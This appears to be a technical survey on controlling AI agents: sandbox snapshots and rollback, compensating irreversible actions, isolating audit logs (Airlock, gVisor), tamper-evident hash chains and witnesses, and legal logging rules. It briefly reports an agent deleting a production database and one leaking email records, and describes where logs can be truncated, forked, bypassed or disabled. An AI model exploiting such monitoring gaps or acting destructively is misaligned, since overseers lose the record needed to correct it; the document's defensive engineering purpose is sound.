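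When Yan's sandbox classifies a harmless read as uncertain, the agent loses about two seconds. Classifying a state-changing command as safe is much more serious because the command then runs without a snapshot, leaving the sandbox nothing to restore even if the command fails with an error.

It is easy to mistake a state-changing command for a read-only one. `find` normally searches for files, but `find . -name "*.csv" -delete` deletes every match. A safe list that checks only the program's name would allow it. In the InfraBench recovery task, opening an SQLite database to inspect it could destroy information the agent needed.

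DeltaBox's optional classifier checks every program in a command, looks for output redirected to a file, and takes a full checkpoint for anything it doesn't recognise. If it misclassifies a write as a read, the change goes into the writable layer and the older files remain in the layers below. Restoring a skipped step means rerunning the commands since the last full checkpoint, so the misclassified command could run twice. Running a command twice is usually a much smaller problem than losing the only copy of a file. Yan's sandbox could get similar protection by sending every write to a separate layer, however the command is classified.

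### Effects outside the sandbox

A local snapshot cannot take back anything that has left the machine, such as a sent email or a leaked password. Yan acknowledges that this limit applies to any request to a remote service. YoloFS can therefore ask the user before a command opens a sensitive file.

Caper avoids most effects outside the container by keeping the network off while a command runs. Its developers argue that an operator could safely allow access to package registries, because a rollback deletes the files downloaded into the container. Sandlock captures changes to files but not network traffic, so a dry run with network access could send a real email.

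When the agent's job is to send something, the harness can delay the action. Wang and Zheng suggest a future version of Sandlock that holds outgoing web requests until the user commits the file changes. This would work for an email, but not for a request whose reply the command needs before it can continue. *CoAgent* (2026), which coordinates several agents working at once, holds back emails and payments until every agent earlier in its ordering has committed its work. Railway's 48-hour soft delete similarly delays deletion on the service's side.

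Compensation means running another action that reverses a command's effect. Database researchers developed this idea as the saga, which splits a long job into steps, each with its own undo action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies sagas to agents. For example, if an agent starts a cloud server and a later check fails, the harness can shut the server down. Compensation may not restore everything, since the owner still pays for the time the server ran.

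The undo action also needs information that the original action may destroy. *CoAgent* therefore requires every reversible tool to have three parts. In a tool that drops a database, "prepare" saves the tables and rows, "exec" drops the database, and "reverse" can rebuild it from the saved copy. *CoAgent* deletes the copy once the agent's session commits, so an error discovered later would be permanent.

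If an action can be neither delayed nor compensated for, the remaining control is approval before it runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions.

Rollback can also cause harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, a later command fails, and the harness restores a snapshot from before the payment. If the snapshot includes the agent's memory, the agent loses its record of paying and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, lists such duplicate actions as a known failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

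The bank could reject the duplicate if the agent used the same unique payment number both times. The harness can also keep its own list of completed outside actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict retries after a restore.

That record has to be stored outside the snapshot, or the rollback will erase it. The audit trail also has to be stored outside, since a log inside the workspace would lose its entry for the command that made the rollback necessary. YoloFS keeps a journal that agents cannot rewind. When an agent returns to an earlier snapshot, YoloFS records the move in the journal and preserves the abandoned changes, so the user can find out what went wrong.

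## What isolation and complete logging cost in running time

An audit trail is safe from an agent only if the agent can't reach the program that writes it. Separating the two adds running time, because the agent's file accesses and connections then have to pass through another program. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) built a strict form of this separation and timed it on agent tasks.

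### Airlock's two virtual machines

Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, meaning the hardware prevents the host's operating system from reading their memory. One runs the agent with its tools and subagents. The other, the Airlock VM, holds the policies, the real credentials and the log. The agent's VM has no usable network connection or disk of its own. When the agent opens a web page or a file, the request goes to the Airlock VM, which checks it against its policies, carries it out and returns the data.

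An agent that breaks out of its container and takes over its VM's kernel still can't change the policy or the log. Taking over the host wouldn't let it change them either, which is the design's main advantage over gVisor or an ordinary microVM. Its security depends instead on the processor, the processor's firmware and the software in the Airlock VM.

No processor with the Arm technology that Airlock needs was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's speed on a development board that imitates the technology in software. They expect real hardware to be faster, mainly because it could deliver signals from the network card and disk without passing them through the host.

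### Why 33% more system time becomes 7% for the user

The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks from the benchmark WildClawBench, six times per task in each setup. The baseline was OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents, with all its parts in one confidential VM. The results therefore show the running time added by splitting the system in two, not by confidential computing itself.

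| Mean time | One VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local tool call | 1.04 s | 1.28 s | +23% |
| System time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Remote tools per task | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Model time per task | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

System time covers shell commands, file accesses and the harness's processing. It made up 18% of the baseline's total running time, so increasing it by a third added about 6% to the total. Small changes in remote tool time and model time account for the rest of the overall change.

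Part of the difference is chance, because an agent doesn't take the same steps every time. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, but the agent also took fewer steps, 7.7 on average instead of 8.7. System time per step, a fairer measure, rose by 28%. Airlock also had to divide the same three processor cores between two VMs, leaving the agent with two, so some of the slowdown may come from the missing core. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

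The user hardly notices the extra system time because the model is slow. If $M$ is the model time, $R$ the time for remote tools, $S$ the system time and $\Delta S$ the increase in system time, the overhead for the user is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta S}{M + R + S} = \frac{5.2}{65.9 + 4.3 + 15.5} \approx 6\%.$$

With a model ten times as fast, $M$ would fall to 6.6 seconds and the same 5.2 seconds would add about 20%. Similarly, an agent that made 100 short local tool calls for each model response would run about 22% slower if each call took as long as in these tests.

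The slowdown also depends on the kind of work. Reads that the agent's VM could serve from memory took almost exactly as long as before. Small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long, because each one had to go through the Airlock VM. Databases make many such writes, so an agent that tests database software could slow down by much more than these averages.

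### The gVisor figures from a healthcare company

In *Caging the Agents*, which describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, Maiti (2026) puts gVisor's overhead at about 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and about 20% to 40% for sequential file reads. At about 15 connections per task, as in Airlock's tests, the connection delay would total less than a tenth of a second. The read overhead is larger than in Airlock, which slowed direct reads by only 3% to 6%, though on different hardware.

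Maiti's figures are probably estimates, since Maiti gives them as approximations and describes no test. The paper's abstract presents gVisor as part of a deployed system, but a later table lists it only in the design the company was migrating to, not in the three earlier versions of its virtual machines.

Maiti considers both overheads acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond and doesn't have to wait for file operations. This reasoning is sound for agents that mostly call outside services, but less convincing for a coding agent, which may read thousands of files to compile a project while the user waits.

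### The cost of Airlock's ledger

The Airlock times above don't include the time taken by its log, called the agent ledger. The ledger records the policies in force, the decision on each file request, and each connection with its destination. It sends these records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones, so an attacker who later took over the Airlock VM could not rewrite the records already stored there.

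A new HTTPS connection must wait until the service confirms its record, because nobody can take back data that has left the machine. File accesses don't have to wait, so the ledger sends their records every two seconds and combines all reads and writes on an open file into one record.

The wait averaged 259 milliseconds per connection, mostly for Microsoft's service to respond. A typical task opened 14.6 connections, mostly to call the model, so the ledger delayed the task by 3.8 seconds. Recording file accesses took only 0.07 seconds per task. The mean task time rose from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, 11% above the baseline with one VM and no ledger.

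Even this ledger doesn't record each request the agent sent to a host, only that it connected. At PocketOS, it would have shown a connection to Railway's API, but not whether the agent listed the volumes or deleted one.

### Writing an entry before or after the action

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, and a power failure in that interval erases it. To make an entry durable, meaning that it survives a crash, the program has to synchronise the file by telling the operating system to write the data to disk at once and waiting for confirmation.

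A harness can synchronise an action's log entry to storage before letting the action proceed, or it can let the action proceed and write entries afterwards in batches. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) argues that every design must make this choice. If the harness releases the action first, there is always an interval in which a crash would erase the only evidence of the action.

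Suppose a group of agents makes $r$ calls per second and the harness writes its log to disk every $T$ seconds. A crash just before a write would lose about $rT$ entries. At 50 calls a second and a write every 0.1 seconds, this is

$$50 \times 0.1 = 5 \text{ entries}.$$

A crash at a random moment would lose half as many on average. With Airlock's two-second interval, the same agents could lose about 100 entries.

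Five entries out of thousands can matter because an agent's own commands can cause a crash. If a command fills the disk or stops the logging program, it is likely to be one of the five.

A durable entry written before the action can record only what the harness was about to do. If the machine crashes during the call, the log will contain an approved request with no result. An investigator would then have to check with the service whether the action took place, but would at least know which service to contact. The harness can write the result as a second entry while the model prepares its next response, much as DeltaBox does with its checkpoints, so usually only the first entry delays the agent.

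### Grouped writes

When calls are frequent, the harness can spend less time making log entries durable by grouping them. It holds several calls for a moment, synchronises all their entries to disk together, and then releases the calls. Because no call proceeds until its entry is on disk, a crash can't erase the record of an action that has started, as it could if the entries were written in batches afterwards.

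Suppose each synchronisation takes 4 milliseconds. If the harness synchronises one entry at a time, it can handle at most 250 calls a second. If 1,000 calls arrive each second, it can collect them for 10 milliseconds and synchronise about 10 at once. The disk is then busy for 4 of every 10 milliseconds, but each call waits about 9 milliseconds on average, 5 for the group to close and 4 for the disk. This assumes that ten small entries take about as long to synchronise as one, which is usually roughly true because most of the time is spent waiting for the device.

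At 50 calls a second, grouping log entries would be a mistake. Calls would arrive 20 milliseconds apart, so most groups would delay a single entry without any benefit.

### Durable receipts for policy decisions

Beshane measured the cost of durable entries with RuntimeGuard-AI, a research prototype. It checks a request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a field that is true only if the record has been synchronised, so a caller can tell a durable record from one that a crash might erase. These are the results on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads:

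| Mode | Requests per second | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 1,717,597 | 0.001 ms |
| Signed record, not synchronised | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| Signed record, synchronised | about 242 | 16 ms |

Synchronising each record reduced the rate by a factor of about 112. Most of the 16 milliseconds was spent in a queue. The prototype writes records one at a time, in order, so adding workers only lengthened the queue. The median latency was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while the rate stayed near 243 requests a second. Grouped writes would probably help, but Beshane didn't test them.

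An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI described logging in the background and reported speeds that the released code did not reproduce. Beshane now treats that mismatch as a design fault and rejects the idea that an audit path can add no running time. The new tests cover only one simple policy on one computer, but they include the delay that the earlier design left out.

For a single agent, the delay is negligible even at the slowest of these speeds. In Airlock's baseline, the agent took about one step every 8.5 seconds, so a 4-millisecond wait per step would add about 0.05% to its running time. If each step made one call, 243 durable records a second would be enough for roughly 2,000 such agents, though the queue would grow long well before that limit. The factor of 112 therefore matters mainly to a company that sends the calls of thousands of agents through one log.

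### A ledger under load

A log can also lose entries without a crash. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system in which one program proposes an action, a second approves it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the record. The system logs every step in one file, the ledger. The ledger was complete when Jing ran the benchmark one action at a time.

The system passed its first test with a perfect score, but its ledger lost records when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also damaged, and the programs that read the ledger skipped them without a warning.

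Jing fixed the loss by making each program lock the file, write its record in one operation and synchronise it. The ledger then lost no records in five repetitions at each number of writers tested, up to eight, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The lock probably contributed most to the fix, since nothing had crashed, but Jing didn't measure the three changes separately.

Searching the ledger also took longer as it grew. Jing's system allows each approval to be used only once, so it has to search the ledger before it acts. At first it read the whole file every time. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Jing estimates that the ledger of a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach this size within a month or two.

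Searching from the end of the file reduced the time for a recent record to 0.83 milliseconds. The oldest record still took 228 milliseconds because the program had to read everything after it. An attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly presenting very old approvals. Jing recommends either splitting the ledger into segments or adding an index, the usual remedy, which stores the position of each record.

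Part of the apparent slowdown in Jing's day-long tests came from the test program, which read the whole ledger to find the last record. After Jing corrected the program, the time per action grew by 4.6 milliseconds for every 10,000 lines, down from 25.1.

### What a hash chain can prove

Durable writing protects a log against crashes, but not against someone who edits it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. If $e_n$ is the $n$th entry and $H$ is the function that computes a digest, each link is

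$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n),$$

where $\|$ means that one piece of data follows the other.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much this detects. They attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. In a fork, the attacker creates two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows each to different people.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and sealed batches | With published digests |
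|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its digest. Sealing the log in batches fixed this. After every 100 events, the recorder built a Merkle tree, combining the events' digests in pairs and then combining the results until one digest represented the whole batch. A fork, in which readers receive different versions of the log, still passed every local check because both versions were valid chains. It could be detected only after the recorder published each batch's digest on a blockchain, where everyone could compare it with the version they had received.

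The scores of 100% follow from the mathematics and mainly confirm that the program works. The recorder could still miss an attacker who cuts off the last 50 entries, because the remaining entries form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting such a cut after an attacker has taken over the machine requires a copy stored elsewhere.

If a tool call bypasses the recorder, it leaves no gap in the chain, because the next recorded event takes its place. Airlock reduces this problem by giving the agent no way out except through the recorder. Its ledger also writes an entry every ten seconds when nothing happens, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped.

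*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) deals with a provider who runs a tool call and then withholds the record. Before each call, the provider's software signs a statement that includes a digest of the tool's name and arguments. The call runs only after the customer's program has checked and stored the statement. If the record never arrives, the customer can prove which call is missing. This works only for calls that go through the provider's software.

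If Ghosh's system can't save an important record, such as one showing the use of a secret, it stops the agent's VM and records how many entries it lost. This prevents unnoticed gaps in the log, but a fault in the logging program also stops the agent's work.

### Checkpoints held by an outside witness

A checkpoint is a signed digest of the whole log at one moment. If a witness on another machine keeps a copy of the checkpoint, even without the log itself, the log's owner can't change or remove anything logged before that moment without detection. *Right to History* (2026) proposes using for agents the method that browsers already rely on to monitor website certificates, in which a short proof shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. It cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

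This protection covers entries only up to the last checkpoint. According to *PCM* (2026), Tracekit, the signing program that Ghosh's system uses, writes a checkpoint every ten seconds while the log is growing, or up to once a second on request. At 50 calls a second, an attacker could remove about 500 entries on the first schedule and 50 on the second. A checkpoint that stays on the same machine doesn't help much, and the sample record in Ghosh's paper has no signature from a witness.

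A witness also can't tell whether an entry was true when the signer signed it. Beshane adds that signed batches don't prove that the policy program ran correctly, since an attacker who replaced the program could sign the replacement's output.

These protections take little time. Agent Flight Recorder needs a median of 48 microseconds per event with everything turned on, compared with 20 for plain logging. The median doesn't reflect the time needed to close each batch. One event in every hundred takes about 30 milliseconds, mostly to sign the digest for publication, which averages about 0.3 milliseconds per event over the batch. The median is far below the 4 milliseconds that Beshane measured for a synchronised write, so the recorder probably doesn't wait for the disk.

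Publishing log digests to a blockchain costs money rather than running time. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one digest per 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. At one event per second, an attacker could then change up to 100 seconds of unpublished entries. Publishing every ten events would reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the cost to about $23. On the main Ethereum network, they estimate $6,885 for 100-event batches, which few operators would pay when an outside witness can provide similar protection.

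### Three logging policies compared

Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls and 77 of them only read data, as in the DeltaBox recording. Writing a durable log entry takes 4 milliseconds on the local disk, as in Beshane's test with one worker, or 259 milliseconds with an outside ledger, as in Airlock.

| Policy | Delay with a local disk | Delay with an outside ledger | What a crash can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
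| Log every call durably before it runs | 0.4 s | 26 s | Results not yet written |
| Log only state changes durably | 0.09 s | 6 s | Recent reads as well |
| Log everything afterwards in batches | About 0.01 s | About 0.01 s | Recent calls of every kind |

At the pace of Airlock's baseline, 100 steps would take about 14 minutes. Logging everything durably to a local disk would add less than half a second, so a developer with one agent has little reason to choose anything weaker. Logging only state changes would save about 0.3 seconds but omit reads, and a read could be the entry that matters most. At PocketOS, for example, an investigator would want to know when the agent read the file that contained the token.

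The second policy also depends on correct labels. If the harness labels a `find` command with `-delete` as a read, a crash could erase the record of a deletion. Requests that only fetch a page need durable entries too, since they can leak data. Airlock makes every new HTTPS connection wait, whether it reads or writes.

An outside ledger protects the log from an attacker who controls the machine, which a local disk can't do, but waiting for it on every call would add 26 seconds, or about 3%, to the running time. An operator could instead synchronise every entry to the local disk and wait for the ledger only before state changes and new connections. A crash would then erase no requests as long as the disk survived, and an attacker could remove only recent reads from the log.

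Batching log entries makes sense for events far more numerous than tool calls. In Airlock's most file-intensive run, the agent's VM made 236,000 file requests during a single task. Synchronising each request, at 4 milliseconds apiece, would have taken almost 16 minutes, while adding them all to a queue took 0.16 seconds. Losing the last two seconds of these detailed records in a crash is acceptable, provided the tool call that caused the requests already has a durable entry.

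## What record-keeping rules ask of an agent's log

An operator can usually choose how quickly a log entry is written to disk, but the law may determine what the entry contains and how long it must be kept. Most of the rules predate AI agents, so applying them to an agent takes some interpretation. They come from fields such as health care and securities trading, where staff and ordinary software have long handled sensitive records.

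### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets logging requirements for high-risk AI systems, a legal category for systems with certain sensitive uses. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Giving an agent a new model or tool could be a substantial modification, and either change would be hard to detect from a log without version numbers.

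Suppose an employer buys an agent that screens job applications. Article 12 governs how the vendor builds it. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the employer. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will hold most of the logs. If the logs are split between them, each must keep its own part, so the contract should settle who can combine the parts.

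Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* confirms the six-month minimum for deployers. Six months may be too short for this employer, who might need a full year of hiring figures to notice that the agent rejected older applicants more often.

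These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III
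- 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I

The EU AI Act prescribes no log format for agent sessions. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a police database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article's only detailed list therefore covers an action that reads data without changing it. It would be hard to argue that a high-risk agent needs to log only state changes, especially if its decisions depend on which job applications it read.

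*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full list of tool calls would fall short, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved 40 rejections without showing whether the recruiter opened any of the applications. This is a good reason to record what the reviewer had on screen and for how long. The paper also claims that logs without such information don't conform to Article 12, but the provision's wording leaves room for disagreement.

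An IETF draft defines a hash-chained audit format for agents, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it comes with no evaluation and no way to disclose selected entries alone.

### Which agents count as high-risk

An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk just because it is an agent. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to their own safety laws, where the AI is typically a safety component.

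The July amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Automation, convenience and help for the user don't qualify on their own. This excludes most coding agents from the product route, but it doesn't affect an agent that screens job applicants, because Annex III lists employment.

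The category therefore depends on what the system is for, whereas the risk scales for tool calls depend on what a call can damage. A hiring agent that only reads and ranks applications can be in the category even if every call it makes would be R0 on Younesi's scale, while a coding agent that can delete a production database, as PocketOS's did, can fall outside it.

A company can also move an agent into the high-risk category by changing its purpose. Under Article 25, an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, which must have logging built in. Borderline cases remain uncertain. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in July 2026.

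### Ten records read, one changed

Two older American rules are a better test of whether logging only state changes is enough, because both already apply. Suppose an agent reads ten patient records at a clinic, or ten client records at a securities firm, to find an outdated phone number, then corrects it in one of them.

The clinic must follow the security rules under HIPAA. The current audit rule, in the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. Opening a patient's record is activity even if nothing changes, though the rule doesn't mention reading. A neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires regular reviews of records such as "audit logs, access reports", and those reviews would be of little use if the logs left out access.

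The clinic can't leave out the reads just because software made them. The access rule in the same section covers "persons or software programs", and HHS, the US health department, describes audit trails in its *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) as covering activity by application processes as well as users. The section also requires a unique name or number for each user. An agent that logs in as a nurse would undermine this, because nobody could tell the nurse's reads from the agent's.

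Logging the whole session as one entry would be risky, even though the clinic could argue that the audit rule allows it because the rule doesn't specify what an entry contains. Maiti notes that HIPAA requires notification within 60 days of an unauthorised disclosure of patient data. If a prompt injection had misled the agent, the clinic would know whom to notify from a log that named the ten records, but it might not be able to rule anybody out if the log showed only that the agent queried the patient table.

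This kind of failure can happen without any change to a record. Maiti cites a red-teaming study in which an agent disclosed 124 email records to someone who wasn't its owner.

The securities firm must follow Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Until 2023, a firm that kept the required records electronically had to use write-once storage, which nobody can erase or overwrite. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) added an alternative, an audit trail that lets the firm recreate an original record after somebody changes or deletes it.

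A staff guide, the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), lists what this trail must include:

- every modification and deletion of a record
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes it
- where applicable, the identity of the individual who did so
- anything else needed to keep the record authentic and to recreate the original

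Reading is not on the list, and the firm can recreate a record without knowing who read it. But the rule requires more detail about the one change. An entry showing that the agent updated a phone number at 10:04 is not enough if the old number is gone.

The rule also refers to an "individual", which leaves some doubt about how to record an agent. The safest approach is to record both the agent and the person whose task it was doing.

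| What the log contains | Health rule | Securities rule |
|---|---|---|
| The change, with the new value only | Falls short, because the reads are missing | Falls short, because the old value is missing |
| The change, with old and new values, time and person | Falls short | Sufficient |
| All ten reads and the change, with the new value only | Probably sufficient | Falls short |
| All ten reads and the change, with old and new values, time and person | Probably sufficient | Sufficient |

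The table covers only these two requirements, and the old value could be in a separate version history. A log of state changes can therefore satisfy the securities rule, but on a natural reading it doesn't satisfy the health rule. Surapani and colleagues' approach to authorisation is similar to the health rule's. They count low-risk reads as tool invocations that need permission and want every consequential action to be traceable to a person.

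### NIST's audit controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Four of its audit controls are especially relevant to an agent's log.

AU-2 requires an organisation to decide which types of event to log, explain why they would be enough to investigate an incident, and review the choice periodically. It doesn't require logging every read, but an operator who leaves reads out has to justify the omission, which would be hard if the agent handles private data. Adding an email tool to a read-only agent would be a good reason to review the choice, because information the agent reads could then leave the organisation.

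AU-3 sets out what a record must establish:

- what type of event occurred
- when it occurred
- where it occurred
- what its source was
- what the outcome was
- which people, programs or objects were involved

"Where" and "source" are easy to confuse in an agent's log. When an agent's script changes a database, the event occurs in the database, but its source is a process in the sandbox. If the database log records only a shared service account, a reader can't tell from it which session made the change.

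AU-9 requires the log and the logging tools to be protected against unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Optional enhancements include storing the log on a separate system and protecting it cryptographically. A hash chain helps detect modification but does not prevent unauthorised access. An agent that can read its own log could find passwords or patient data from earlier sessions, so the log needs limits on reading as well as writing.

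When logging fails, AU-5 requires the organisation to alert the responsible staff within a set time and take whatever further action it has chosen in advance. NIST's examples of such action include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and no longer generating new ones. An organisation can therefore comply while letting an agent continue unrecorded, as long as it chose that response beforehand and alerts the responsible staff in time.

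NIST has also started work specific to agents. An August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays, or adapted selections of SP 800-53 controls, for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Maiti, the initiative prioritised agent identity, authorisation and security but had published no implementation guidance by March. The concept paper and the announcement create no requirements, so they don't replace the general audit controls.

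### Stopping the agent or continuing unrecorded

If logging fails, an operator can stop the agent, as Ghosh's system does when it can't save an important record. But then anyone who can crash the logging program can also stop the agent. Letting the agent continue avoids this but gives an attacker a reason to disable the log first.

Whether an agent should stop when its logging fails depends on what it can access. A coding agent in a sandbox with no network and no private files can reasonably finish running its tests, because a developer can inspect or discard the result. An agent that reads patient records should stop, because every further read would leave a gap in the log that the health rule requires. An agent that makes payments or deletes data should also stop.

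Even then, the harness shouldn't interrupt a call in progress. Stopping a database migration halfway through could cause more damage than an unrecorded action would. It is usually safer to let the current call finish, save its result if possible, and refuse the next one. For a sequence of calls that must all succeed or fail together, the operator should decide in advance whether the harness completes or reverses it.

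An optional enhancement to AU-5 offers a compromise. When logging fails, the system shuts down fully or partly, or continues with limited functions, unless it has another way to log. An agent's harness could switch to a small local log if the main one fails and stop only if both do. Limited functions could mean allowing searches of public documentation but refusing access to patient records and all state changes. Limiting functions this way, like logging only state changes, depends on accurate risk labels.

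People who depend on an agent should be able to keep working when it is stopped. The HIPAA rule requires a procedure for obtaining necessary health information in an emergency. If doctors normally find records through an agent, the hospital needs another way to get them, with its own log.

### Personal data in a permanent log

If the harness saves every tool result in full, the session at the clinic adds copies of ten medical records to the log. Because the log then contains health information, the HIPAA rule also requires the clinic to record who reads it.

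For a clinic in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds stricter limits. Article 5 restricts personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and limits how long an organisation can keep it. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Erasure conflicts with a hash chain, which makes the removal of an old entry detectable.

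The right to erasure doesn't apply to personal data that EU or member-state law obliges an organisation to keep. This exception should cover the AI Act's six-month retention requirement for data the log needs. An obligation under American law doesn't qualify, so a firm that keeps a European client's data only because of the SEC's rule would need another ground, such as defending a legal claim.

Redaction is the simplest way to reduce the conflict. The harness could record that the agent read the phone number in record 206 without saving the number itself, and the clinic could still tell which patients a leak affected. But redaction can also remove evidence. If a patient's notes contained a prompt injection, an investigator would know that the agent had read the notes but not what was in them. The record number is also still personal data, because the clinic can connect it to a patient.

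Another option is to put only a digest of the content in the log. In the recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the hash-chained log contains digests and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder encrypts the full content and stores it separately. An auditor can later check the content against the digest, but someone with only the log can't read the content directly.

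A plain digest doesn't always hide the data. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so anyone can compute the digest of each one and look for a match. Including a long random value in the calculation prevents this as long as that value stays secret. Even then, the digest may count as personal data while the organisation can link it to someone.

An organisation can also encrypt the content and destroy the key when somebody has a right to erasure. The encrypted copies become unreadable, including those in old backups, and the hash chain remains intact because the digests haven't changed. This works only if nobody can recover the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive theirs in two steps. A master secret produces a key $K_t$ for each batch $t$, and this key produces a separate one for each event $i$:

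$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, i),$$

where HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. This lets an operator give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But it is unsuitable for erasing a single event. If the operator destroyed $k_{t,i}$, anyone with the batch key could compute it again, and anyone with the master secret could recompute the batch key. Destroying the master secret would make every event unreadable. For erasure, each key has to be random and independent, or the operator has to delete every copy of the encrypted content.

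The harness should also encrypt each person's data with a separate key, even when one tool call returns several people's records. If it encrypts ten patients' records as a single item, erasing one patient's data makes the other nine records unreadable.

According to the SEC, a cloud company that stores a securities firm's required records can sign a simpler undertaking if the firm has independent access to them. That option isn't available if the firm has to ask the cloud company to decrypt the records. A firm that wants to use this option should keep its own keys, and it shouldn't destroy the key to an old value while the SEC's rule requires it to be able to recreate the record.

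### Fields for one entry

Log designs differ most over how much of the model's text to keep. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a session log with the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, and all tool arguments and results. They work for JFrog, a software company, and describe the design without reporting on its use. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. They note that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

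The second approach fits the rules better. None of the rules discussed here specifically requires logging the model's reasoning, which may repeat private data from earlier tool results and is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The user's request is more useful to log because it helps show whether somebody authorised the action.

Kainan and Hershman require the harness's name and version but leave the agent's identity and the model optional. An operator of a high-risk agent should require those too, because otherwise the log may not show that the model has changed. Their separate signed statement about the finished work always names an accountable owner, which helps connect a session to a person.

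The table shows how one entry could serve all these rules, using the corrected phone number as an example.

| Field | Example | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session and entry number | Session 88, entry 11 | Connect related actions and reveal missing entries |
| Start and end time | 10:04:07 to 10:04:08 | Securities rule, AU-3 |
| Person, agent and any parent agent | Receptionist 31, agent 5, none | Health rule's user identification, securities rule, AU-3 |
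| Request | Correct outdated phone numbers | Show what the person authorised |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Exact version of each | Detect substantial modifications under the AI Act |
| Action, source and target | Update from sandbox 2 to the phone field of record 206 | Health rule, AU-3 |
| Decision and approval | Allowed by rule 14, no human approval | Monitoring under the AI Act |
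| Outcome | Success | AU-3 |
| Content before and after | Links to two encrypted values, with their digests | Securities rule's recreation of the original |
| Deletion date for each value | Set by the applicable rule | Retention rules and GDPR |
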